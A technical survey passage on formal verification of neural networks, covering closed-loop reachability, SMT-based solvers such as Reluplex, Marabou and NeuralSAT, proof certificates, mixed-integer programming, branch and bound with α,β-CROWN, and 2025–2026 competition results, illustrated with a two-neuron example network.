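In a closed loop, the verifier alternates between analyzing the network and analyzing the physical system (the plant). It starts with a set of states, computes the set of commands the network can give, and then computes the set of states the plant can be in at the next command. The next round starts from those states. The plant must also be unable to reach a forbidden state at any moment between commands. The verifier can also work backward from the forbidden states, as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu.

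Errors that are harmless in one step can become serious after several. Suppose the continuous robot starts 2 to 3 metres from the wall. Its controller, a network with a single ReLU, sets the speed to ReLU(d − 1) metres per second when the gap is d metres. The robot holds each speed for half a second, so the gap after one step is d − 0.5·ReLU(d − 1). As long as d is at least 1, this equals 0.5d + 0.5, so the robot slows down and never gets closer than 1 metre.

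A verifier that stores the gap and the speed as separate intervals gets a different result:

| Step | True gap (m) | Gap computed with intervals (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 1 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 to 1.5 | 0.25 to 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.125 to 1.25 | −0.5 to 2.5 |

After one step, the computed gap can be as small as 1 metre because the intervals combine the smallest starting gap, 2 metres, with the highest speed, 2 metres per second. But the robot drives at that speed only when the gap is 3 metres. The second step starts from this overly large set and repeats the error, so the computed gap falls below the required 0.5 metres. After the third step, the set includes a collision.

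Star sets avoid this error because the same coefficients can describe both the plant's state and the network's command. *NNV* (2020), which describes the first version of the tool behind NNV3, explains that sharing coefficients prevents the over-approximation from exploding when the plant is linear. For the robot, the starting gap is 2.5 + 0.5a, where a is between −1 and 1. The speed is 1.5 + 0.5a, so the gap after one step is 1.75 + 0.25a, or exactly 1.5 to 2 metres.

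In real problems, each unstable ReLU adds some error, and so does a plant that moves along curves. Many tools represent the plant's motion with Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and an interval that bounds the remaining error. Frequent commands increase the total error, because the error from each round carries over to the next.

A closed-loop proof normally also holds only up to a fixed time, unless a computed set fits inside an earlier one. If the robot starts between 1 and 3 metres from the wall, the gap after one step is between 1 and 2 metres. This is within the starting range, so the same argument applies to every later step and the robot is safe forever.

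### What closed-loop tools could prove in 2026

Sasaki and colleagues report how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks, all on the same hardware. Some benchmarks have several versions, so a tool could attempt up to 23 cases.

| Tool | Main set representations | Cases attempted | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
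| CROWN-Reach | CROWN bounds for the network, Taylor models for the plant | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes for the network, Taylor models for the plant | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | Intervals and polytopes | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The controllers are small. None has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the most complex takes 12 inputs and gives 6 outputs. The longest benchmark covers 40 seconds of operation.

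Easy cases take seconds. In one benchmark, a cruise control must keep a safe distance when the car in front brakes. All four tools proved it safe for the required 5 seconds, in times ranging from 0.12 seconds for immrax to 3.2 seconds for CORA. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges were shrunk to a hundredth of their width.

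Refutations are also useful. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend, must keep more than 100 feet of vertical distance from an intruder over ten one-second steps. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved three of the eight cases safe and found violations in the other five, all of which start with faster descents. If the pilot responds in the worst permitted way, only the slowest of the four initial descents is safe. A simulated run can suggest a violation, but rounding errors make it unreliable as proof, so CORA recomputes the run with sets before reporting it.

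The results for immrax are not quite comparable with the others, because it models the network as adjusting its command continuously, while the benchmarks hold each command until the next one. This difference can affect whether a system is safe. If the robot started 3 metres from the wall and held each speed for 2 seconds, it would drive 4 metres and hit the wall, but with continuous adjustment the same controller would always keep it more than 1 metre away. On a pendulum benchmark, immrax found a violation where the other tools had proved the property. On a benchmark for controlling the attitude of a spacecraft-like body, the report's results table lists the immrax case as refuted, but its text describes the property as verified.

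Two benchmarks remained unsolved in their original form. One requires a controller to balance a pole on a cart, sending a new command every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, 500 in all. CORA solved it only with the starting ranges reduced to 40% of their size. In the other, a spacecraft approaching a docking target must obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear limit for the difficulty. The limit may not be the whole explanation, since CORA's computed set of positions also grew out of control while simulated runs remained stable.

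Training can make a controller easier to verify. In a navigation benchmark, a robot must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. The organisers trained two networks of the same size for this task, one in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of states to reduce the effect of small uncertainties. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second. This is one small example, but it supports the review's recommendation to bring formal methods into training.

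Progress from 2025 to 2026 was mostly in speed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same 12 benchmarks with five tools, the four above and NNV. The four that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same cases. JuliaReach cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but the cart and spacecraft benchmarks remained unsolved.

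## SMT solving and abstraction refinement: searching for a counterexample by logic

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solving works in the opposite direction to reachability analysis. It starts from the forbidden region and searches for an input that leads there. The verifier writes the network, the precondition and the negation of the desired property as one logical formula. Any values that make the formula true include a counterexample. If no values do, the formula is unsatisfiable and the property holds.

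A satisfiability (SAT) solver handles variables that are either true or false. An SMT solver also handles constraints from a theory, which for ReLU networks is the arithmetic of linear equations and inequalities over the real numbers.

### The two-neuron network as a formula

The encoding gives each ReLU two variables: b for the value that enters it and f for the value that leaves it. A violation of N(x) ≤ 0.6 must then satisfy all of the following:

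- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- b₁ = x and b₂ = x − 0.5
- f₁ = ReLU(b₁) and f₂ = ReLU(b₂)
- y = f₁ − 2f₂
- y > 0.6

Everything here is linear except the two ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on (b ≥ 0 and f = b) or off (b ≤ 0 and f = 0), so together they give four cases.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Possible inputs | Output y | Can y exceed 0.6? | Can y exceed 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0 | no | no |
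| on | off | 0 to 0.5 | x | no | yes, if x > 0.4 |
| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | 1 − x | no | yes, if x < 0.6 |
| off | on | none | – | no | no |

All four cases contradict y > 0.6, so the formula is unsatisfiable and N(x) ≤ 0.6 holds. The stricter property N(x) ≤ 0.4 fails, and a solver might return x = 0.45 as a counterexample. Running the network on this input confirms the counterexample, because the second ReLU is off and the output is 0.45.

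General-purpose SMT solvers use an arrangement known as DPLL(T), in which a SAT engine chooses which ReLUs are on and a theory solver checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. In the worst case the engine tries all 2ⁿ combinations, and in practice it often comes close. Katz and colleagues gave four such solvers eight simple satisfiable problems on ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. Z3 and CVC4 solved none of them, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' own solver for ReLU networks, solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

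### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and lets some values lie outside their bounds while it searches. To bring a variable's value within its bounds, simplex changes one of the variables on which it depends. If none of these can move in the right direction, the constraints have no solution.

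Reluplex also lets a ReLU be temporarily wrong, so that f differs from ReLU(b), and repairs it by changing either b or f. Suppose it searches the two-neuron network for an input with y ≥ 0.45, which would violate N(x) ≤ 0.4:

1. It starts with x = 0, so b₁ = 0 and b₂ = −0.5, and sets f₁, f₂ and y to 0. The output is too low.
2. Since y = f₁ − 2f₂ and f₂ is already at its minimum of 0, only f₁ can raise the output. Reluplex sets f₁ to 0.45, which brings y to 0.45.
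3. The first ReLU is now wrong, because b₁ is still 0. Reluplex raises b₁ to 0.45. This makes x = 0.45 and b₂ = −0.05.
4. Both ReLUs are now correct and every bound holds, so x = 0.45 is a counterexample.

The search never had to split a ReLU into its on and off cases. But repairs don't always succeed. If the target is y ≥ 0.6, each repair of one ReLU breaks the other, and x climbs from 0.6 to 0.8 to 1.2, which is outside the permitted range. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs and splits a ReLU into its two cases once the count reaches five.

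Tighter bounds can make even that split unnecessary. If y is at least 0.6 and f₂ is at least 0, then f₁ must be at least 0.6. The first ReLU is therefore on and x is at least 0.6, so the second ReLU is on too. The output is then 1 − x, which is at most 0.4, contradicting the assumption that y is at least 0.6. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often had to split only about 10% of the ReLUs, because tighter bounds settled the rest.

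This is why Reluplex could handle networks with 300 ReLUs. Proving property φ3 on 42 networks took under eight hours in total and about 1,240 splits per network, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Property φ1 was much harder. It limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.

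A counterexample can also show that a property was badly chosen. Property φ2 requires that in similar situations "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks for which it gave an answer. Katz and colleagues report that these violations later proved acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

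### Marabou

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex and has since replaced its core. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its default procedure, DeepSoI, which adds up how far each ReLU is from being correct and tries to bring the total to zero. A total of zero, with all linear constraints satisfied, gives a counterexample. After step 2 of the run above, the total is 0.45, all from the first ReLU.

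Marabou also uses a technique from reachability analysis. At each new search state, it computes CROWN-style bounds for the whole network and passes them to the solver, which can then fix some ReLUs as active or inactive without splitting them.

Marabou has become a standard component in other researchers' work, and five of the eleven studies that Newcomb and Ochoa place in this family rely on it. Nuhu and colleagues (2022) use a search heuristic to propose unsafe regions of the input space, and Marabou checks whether the network violates the property there. Samadi and colleagues (2024) flip bits in a network's stored weights, as radiation can do in hardware, and use Marabou to find which properties then fail. DeepCert, by Paterson and colleagues (2021), encodes changes to an image as constraints and checks whether any permitted change alters the label. The other two of the five concern abstraction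 refinement.

Other applications go beyond classifiers and controllers. Wu and colleagues describe how Marabou was used to check Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on shared computers. The property to prove was that users cannot get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved this for the vast majority of the job profiles examined and found violations for some.

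### Learning from contradictions

When a SAT solver's search reaches a contradiction, only a few of its earlier choices may be responsible. In clause learning, the solver works out which choices caused the contradiction and records a rule, called a clause, that forbids that combination from then on.

According to Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Reluplex sacrificed much of this benefit when it moved the choices about ReLUs out of the SAT engine and into the arithmetic. Their verifier, NeuralSAT, moves them back. It gives the SAT engine one true-or-false variable per ReLU and uses linear programming and CROWN-style bounds to detect contradictions. On the two-neuron network, a proof of N(x) ≤ 0.6 could go as follows:

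1. The bounds give y ≤ 0.75, which doesn't exclude a violation. NeuralSAT chooses the second ReLU and turns it off.
2. Now x is at most 0.5, and the new bounds give y ≤ 0.5, a contradiction. NeuralSAT records the clause "the second ReLU is on" and undoes its choice.
3. The clause forces x to be at least 0.5, so the first ReLU must be on too. The output is 1 − x, at most 0.5, which is again a contradiction. No choices remain to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

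With only two ReLUs, this is no better than splitting into two cases, but it helps in larger networks. If the solver has fixed 20 ReLUs and only three of them caused the contradiction, the clause excludes that combination of three wherever it might recur. In a network with n ReLUs, a clause about c of them rules out 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ combinations. On the largest network that Duong and colleagues tested, which had 62,464 neurons, the average clause involved only 16 of them.

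NeuralSAT also restarts its search after 300 search states or 50 seconds, up to three times. It discards its choices but keeps the clauses, so it can try the splits in a different order without revisiting combinations the clauses already rule out.

NeuralSAT proved 58 of 60 hard image-classification problems, 20 more than it proved without restarts. Both versions learned clauses, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of clause learning. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting without learned clauses would amount to rerunning the verifier with another random seed, but they did not test that version. α,β-CROWN, which did not learn clauses, proved all 60. Clause learning therefore helps an SMT-style search compete on large networks, but these results don't show that it is the best way to verify them.

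On the small ACAS Xu networks, the 2021 version of Marabou proved 138 instances and NeuralSAT proved 137, but Marabou could not run on the larger image benchmarks. NeuralSAT placed fourth in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report, and Marabou did not enter.

### Verifying a smaller network instead

Abstraction refinement reduces the size of the problem before the solver starts. The verifier builds a smaller network that over-approximates the original, meaning that its output on any input is at least as close to a violation as the original's.

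A verifier can shrink a network by merging neurons. If two neurons in a layer both raise the output, the verifier can replace them with one neuron whose value is never below either of theirs, and give it the sum of their outgoing weights. The new network's output is then never lower than the original's, so any upper limit on the new output also applies to the original. If both neurons lower the output, the replacement's value must never be above either of theirs.

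The two neurons in the running example pull in opposite directions, so this rule can't merge them. But the second one only ever lowers the output, and removing it also gives a safe over-approximation, A(x) = ReLU(x). Three properties show the possible outcomes:

- N(x) ≤ 1 holds for the small network and therefore for the original.
- N(x) ≤ 0.4 fails for the small network, for instance at x = 0.45. The original also outputs 0.45 there, so the counterexample is genuine.
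- N(x) ≤ 0.6 fails for the small network, for instance at x = 0.8. The original outputs only 0.2 there, so the counterexample is spurious.

After a spurious counterexample, the verifier refines the small network by restoring some of the lost detail, and tries again. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes this loop as a general strategy of formal verification, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). In the example, refinement restores the second neuron, and the solver then proves the property on the original network. In the worst case, the loop has to go all the way back to the original network, and the earlier rounds are wasted.

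Residual reasoning, a method by Elboher and colleagues (2024), saves some of that effort. An ordinary loop discards its search after each refinement, but residual reasoning keeps a formula that describes the parts already proved safe, and the solver skips them in the next round. This is hard because refinement changes the neurons, while the solver records its progress by which neurons are on or off. Elboher and colleagues proved the method sound and complete and built it into Marabou.

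CLEVEREST, by Zhao and colleagues (2022), also builds an over-approximating network, refines it using counterexamples and verifies each version with Marabou. Newcomb and Ochoa state that abstraction refinement can be substantially faster than verifying the full network. The speedup depends on the property, because one that holds by a wide margin may need only a crude abstraction, while one that barely holds can require the verifier to restore most of the network.

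Marabou's own CEGAR mode handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which no finite set of linear pieces can represent exactly. Instead of merging neurons, the solver starts with a rough linear approximation of the function and refines it where it is loose enough to allow a spurious counterexample.

### Other networks and closed loops

An SMT formula can describe almost any computation that consists of arithmetic and choices, so the method extends to unusual networks. Newcomb and Ochoa include three examples:

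- Quantized networks store numbers with few digits. Bachiri and colleagues (2025) replace this fixed-point arithmetic, which is too costly for SMT solvers at scale, with exact fractions. After the solver has proved the property for the fractional network, they account for the rounding error to extend the result to the original.
- Spiking networks communicate through pulses over time. Banerjee and colleagues (2023) use a true-or-false variable for whether each neuron fires at each time step, and real variables for its electrical potential. A counterexample is a sequence of input pulses.
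- Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks are a type of recurrent network. Moradkhani and colleagues (2023) encode the update rule and search for a violation with bounded model checking, which covers a limited number of steps.

SMT solving can also prove that a closed loop is safe forever, without computing its states step by step. The proof needs an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. For the continuous robot, the requirement itself is an inductive invariant. To check this, the solver looks for a gap d with d ≥ 0.5 whose next value, d − 0.5·ReLU(d − 1), is below 0.5. If the ReLU is off, the robot stands still and the gap stays the same. If it is on, d is at least 1, and the next gap is also at least 1 metre. No such d exists, so a robot that starts with the required gap always keeps it. Within each step the robot only moves forward, so the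 gap is smallest at the end of the step.

Zhou and Tripakis (2024) divide such proofs between a neural network verifier, which handles the part about the controller, and an SMT solver, which handles the part about its environment. Finding the invariant is often the hard part, because a requirement can hold on every run without being inductive.

Genin and colleagues (2021) also study a closed-loop system, with a controller trained to avoid vertical collisions between aircraft. They divide the critical situations into small cubes, compute a range of safe commands for each, and use an SMT solver to check whether the network's commands always stay within that range. The result is a map of verified and potentially unsafe cubes, which is more informative to an engineer than a single failed proof.

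### Proofs that another program can check

An "unsatisfiable" result is harder to check than a counterexample. Verifiers are large programs, and most use rounded arithmetic for speed. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 simplex steps and corrected it if necessary, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness. Five studies rely on Marabou, so a single fault in it could affect almost half the studies in this family.

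Verifying the verifier is usually impractical. With *proof production*, the verifier instead outputs a certificate for each "unsatisfiable" result, and a much simpler program can check that certificate. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that users then need to trust only the checker.

The certificate uses Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints. Suppose the variables V must satisfy A·V = 0 and lie between bounds l and u. These constraints have no solution exactly when some list of multipliers w combines the equations into an expression whose maximum within the bounds is negative. This contradicts the equations, which require the expression to equal zero.

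For the two-neuron network with both ReLUs on, the equations are f₁ = x, f₂ = x − 0.5 and y = f₁ − 2f₂. Multiplying them by 1, −2 and 1 and adding them gives y = 1 − x. Since x is at least 0.5, y is at most 0.5, so it can't exceed 0.6. The checker needs only the multipliers and simple arithmetic to confirm this.

A full certificate is a tree. Each branching point records a split of a ReLU into on and off, and each leaf contains the multipliers for one case. The tree can also contain lemmas, which are tighter bounds the verifier derived during its search. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* proves that the time to check one list of multipliers grows linearly with the size of the constraints. But *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number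 of neurons.

The resulting certificates are often too large to be practical. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Marabou's proofs for ACAS Xu contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers on average. On 57 of 180 problems, the verifier ran out of its 16 GB of memory.

In their remedy, the verifier first traces each contradiction back to the lemmas used to derive it and deletes the rest. It then looks for remaining lemmas that the proof doesn't need. In the example above, y would have to exceed 0.6 but can be at most 0.5, a margin of 0.1. If a lemma had tightened the bound on y by only 0.05, the contradiction would still hold without it.

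| ACAS Xu | Original proofs | After the first step | After both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of lists | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 |
| Average checking time | 66 s | 9 s | 8 s |
| Average verification time | 266 s | 300 s | 295 s |
| Properties proved, of 180 problems | 82 | 107 | 104 |
| Problems that exhausted memory | 57 | 0 | 11 |

The first step accounts for most of the reduction in proof size. Adding the second makes the proofs slightly smaller, but the verifier then solves slightly fewer problems within its limits. Across six benchmarks, the best-performing version reduced proof size by 37–82% and proof-checking time by 30–88%, but increased verification time by 7–20%.

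The checker must be reliable too. Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic, so it can make the same kind of error as the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first checker for neural network proofs that is itself proved correct. This checker doesn't support some basic optimizations that verifiers use, which restricts it to small networks.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise. It combines Marabou with an established SAT solver, learns clauses from its own proofs and writes the proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs. An independent program, Carcara, then checks them with exact arithmetic. Carcara has not itself been proved correct, but it is much smaller than PICID.

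More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed. PICID returned one unsound result, and the proof of that result showed which steps might have caused the error. A verifier without certificates would have given the same wrong answer with no warning. The certificates don't yet cover preprocessing, in which Marabou simplifies the network and the property before the search, so the checker would miss a mistake made there.

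## Integer programming and branch and bound

An SMT solver treats "on or off" as a logical choice and leaves the arithmetic to a separate procedure. Integer programming represents the choice as a number, so one solver can handle both the choice and the arithmetic. A linear program maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. A mixed-integer program also restricts some variables to whole numbers. Companies use these programs to plan schedules and deliveries, so fast general-purpose solvers already exist.

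The solver returns the largest value the network's output can reach. For the two-neuron network this is 0.5, so N(x) ≤ 0.6 holds, as does any other upper limit exactly when it is at least 0.5.

### One binary variable per ReLU

Suppose a ReLU is unstable, with an input z between l and u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the ReLU's output y with a binary variable a, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off, and four inequalities:

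- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0. If a = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ z, so y must equal z. In each case the other upper limit on y has no effect, because z always lies between l and u.

The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The four inequalities then describe exactly the triangle relaxation. For the first hidden node of the two-neuron network, they include f₁ ≤ a₁ and f₁ ≤ x + 1 − a₁. The relaxed maximum is at x = 0.5, where a₁ = 0.75, f₁ = 0.75 and f₂ = 0, so the bound on the output is 0.75, the same as with the triangle.

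But a₁ = 0.75 isn't a whole number, so the solver branches and tries both permitted values:

- With a₁ = 0, f₁ is 0 and the output is at most 0.
- With a₁ = 1, f₁ equals x and the output is at most x − 2·max(0, x − 0.5), which peaks at 0.5.

The larger of these is 0.5, so N(x) ≤ 0.6 holds.

Branching on the second ReLU instead would not have lowered the bound unless the solver also recomputed the first node's limits. Both branches still permit x = 0.5, where the relaxed first node can output 0.75. If the solver does recompute the limits, then in the branch where the second ReLU is off, x is at most 0.5, so u for the first node drops from 1 to 0.5 and the bound falls to 0.5. Much of the research on these solvers concerns which ReLU to split and how much time to spend tightening l and u.

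### Why some large networks are easy

A ReLU that is always on or always off needs no binary variable, so tight limits on the ReLUs' inputs can eliminate many of these variables before the search begins. Tjeng and colleagues compute quick interval limits for every node and solve linear programs only where those limits don't determine the sign of the input.

They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLUs, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, only 121 ReLUs per image remained unstable, and verification took 3.5 seconds. Replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of the two magnitudes, raised the average time to 4,598 seconds. Another network with the same architecture but different training had 546 unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds, so the total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to difficulty.

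The method gave an exact error rate for the digit classifier. It mislabels 4.38% of the test images, either as they are or after some permitted change, and the solver proved that no permitted change causes an error on the rest. A strong attack had found errors for only 4.11%, and the best earlier proof method could guarantee only that the rate was at most 5.82%.

The largest network Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 units, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. The result is less impressive because the network was trained for provable robustness and mislabelled 73% of the colour images in its test set, even when they were unaltered.

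### Quantized networks and monotonicity

Integer programming also suits low-precision (quantized) networks because linear inequalities over whole numbers can represent their rounding exactly. After adding up weighted inputs, such a network typically divides the sum s by a power of two and rounds. If it divides by 16 and rounds down, the result is the whole number q that satisfies 16q ≤ s ≤ 16q + 15. For example, if s = 37, then q = 2.

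Two of the four studies that Newcomb and Ochoa place in this family encode quantized networks. Mistry and colleagues (2022) translate them into mixed-integer programs. QVIP, by Zhang and colleagues (2022), uses integer linear constraints to check local robustness and to find the largest change an input can tolerate. It was about two orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. Because the encoding includes the network's rounding, a proof applies to the quantized network itself. A proof about the original network might not hold after quantization, since rounding can change the answer near a decision boundary.

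Vidot and colleagues (2022) apply mixed-integer programming to an avionics network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. They check whether the network is monotonic, meaning that the estimate never gets shorter when a change makes braking more difficult. Because monotonicity compares two runs, the program contains two copies of the network, and the solver looks for a pair of inputs whose outputs are in the wrong order. The two-neuron network, for example, is not monotonic because it outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5 but 0 at x = 1.

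Their method also bounds the share of the input space in which monotonicity fails. For the two-neuron network, the output falls only between 0.5 and 1, a quarter of the input range. This tells an engineer more than a bare "violated" does, because a fault confined to a small known region may be one that the rest of the system can avoid. (The family's fourth study uses a barrier certificate, and its placement here is debatable.)

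### The search that the methods share

The solver's procedure on the two-neuron network is an example of branch and bound, a search that splits a problem into cases and discards each case whose computed bound already settles it. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the general algorithm, which they credit to Bunel and colleagues (2018):

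1. Put the whole problem in a queue.
2. Take a problem from the queue and compute a bound with a sound but incomplete verifier.
3. If the bound proves the property, discard the problem.
4. Otherwise choose a ReLU, split the problem into "on" and "off", and add both cases to the queue.
5. If the queue is empty, the property holds. If every ReLU in a case is fixed and the bound still fails, the property is false.

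Step 2 can use any sound verifier, and a tool can split the input range instead of a ReLU. With these two choices left open, the algorithm covers much of what the reachability and SMT families do.

| Method | What it splits | How it bounds each case |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming | Binary variables | Linear programs |
| Reluplex | ReLUs that repeated repairs fail to fix | Simplex and tighter variable bounds |
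| NeuralSAT | ReLUs, with clauses learned from contradictions | CROWN-style bounds and linear programs |
| Exact star sets | Every unstable ReLU | Exact sets |
| CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor | The set of starting states | CROWN bounds and Taylor models |
| α,β-CROWN | Mostly ReLUs | CROWN bounds with adjustable slopes and multipliers |

Exact star sets are an exception because the basic method splits whenever it can and never uses a bound to stop early. This helps explain why they timed out on nine ACAS Xu instances.

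Ordinary branch and bound checks every case on the way down a path of splits, even though the bound usually improves steadily until the case becomes provable. Ren and colleagues instead split several ReLUs at once, then search deeper or shallower for the depth at which the case becomes provable. This cut the average time by 17–30% on 500 image-classification problems. The method assumes that the bound never gets worse along a path, but it can, because α,β-CROWN re-optimises its slopes after a split and may end up with a worse bound. The assumption held on at least 97% of paths for four of the five networks tested, and on 72% for the fifth.

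### α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN is the most successful tool of this kind. It computes a first bound with α-CROWN and, if that fails to prove the property, starts splitting ReLUs. The difficulty is that a split adds a condition. If the second ReLU is off, x is at most 0.5, but plain CROWN has no way to use this and still considers every x up to 1.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. If a case requires z ≥ 0, then β·z is never negative within that case, so adding it to an upper bound keeps the bound valid. If the case requires z ≤ 0, −β·z is added instead. The verifier then adjusts β to make the bound as low as possible.

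With the second ReLU of the two-neuron network off, CROWN gives N(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, a bound that reaches 1 at x = 1. This ReLU is off only when x ≤ 0.5, so the verifier adds β(0.5 − x) to the bound. At β = 0.5 the x terms cancel and the bound becomes 0.75. The table gives the bound for each possible first split, using the best lower slopes.

| Case | Ignoring the condition | With the best β | After also narrowing the input range |
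|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU off (x ≤ 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First ReLU on (x ≥ 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second ReLU off (x ≤ 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Second ReLU on (x ≥ 0.5) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Wang and colleagues prove that, if the limits l and u stay fixed, the best α and β give exactly the bound that a linear program would. This is why the third column contains 0.75, the value the integer program gave when it branched on the second node. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can take a few optimisation steps and remain sound without finding the best multipliers.

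The tool can choose which ReLU to split with a heuristic called filtered smart branching, which uses a quick estimate to select a few candidates, computes actual bounds for each, and keeps the best. Here it would choose the first ReLU, and one split would finish the proof.

Multipliers can also show that a case is impossible. No input turns the first ReLU off and the second on, because x can't be both at most 0 and at least 0.5. The output formula in this case is 1 − 2x. Adding 8·(−x) and 10·(x − 0.5) gives a bound of −4, and larger multipliers can lower the bound without limit, which shows that the case is empty. Plain CROWN cannot detect this, so on its own it doesn't make branch and bound complete. With the multipliers, the method is both sound and complete, at least in exact arithmetic.

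The practical advantage is speed, since a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on three small image classifiers, using 100 properties for each and a one-hour limit per property. On one network, an older branch-and-bound tool based on linear programs examined about 1,000 cases per property, averaged 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36% of properties. β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases per property, averaged 118 seconds and timed out on 3%. A mixed-integer solver timed out on 68%. The figures for the older tools came from their own developers, so the hardware may differ, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

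In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a later extension of the tool that uses split conditions to discard parts of a case and tighten the limits inside the network, as in the table's last column. This cut the running time by more than half on one type of control problem. The tool also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove impossible points from the relaxation. For smaller networks, it still uses the mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, with limits from α-CROWN.

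### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won the verification competition VNN-COMP in 2021, 2025 and 2026. Ladner and colleagues report the 2026 results. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the organisers ran all 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points, an unresolved instance earned none, and an incorrect answer cost 150. On each benchmark the best tool received a score of 100 and the others a proportional share, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

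| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |

The winner solved 94% of the instances, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Almost a third of the instances came from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers. The winner solved all of those and 91% of the rest.

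The surprise was vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. They describe it as "vibe-coded", which usually means that a person tells an AI system what to build and has it write most of the code. It combines zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, adjustable CROWN slopes and its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. In its first year, it overtook NeuralSAT and PyRAT, which had come second and third in 2025. It lost no points for incorrect answers. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the code is sound, and probably few people have read all of it closely.

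Verifiers have clearly improved on ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances, with a time limit of less than two minutes per instance. These include φ1 on the four networks where Reluplex had run out of time. An extended track added 50 monotonicity properties, and four tools found violations of all of them.

### Size and difficulty

The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 instances, but some of them allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs stable.

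Some much smaller networks were harder to verify. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 instances for two vision transformers, which have about 70,000 parameters each and use operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly +1 or −1, no tool proved any property, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances.

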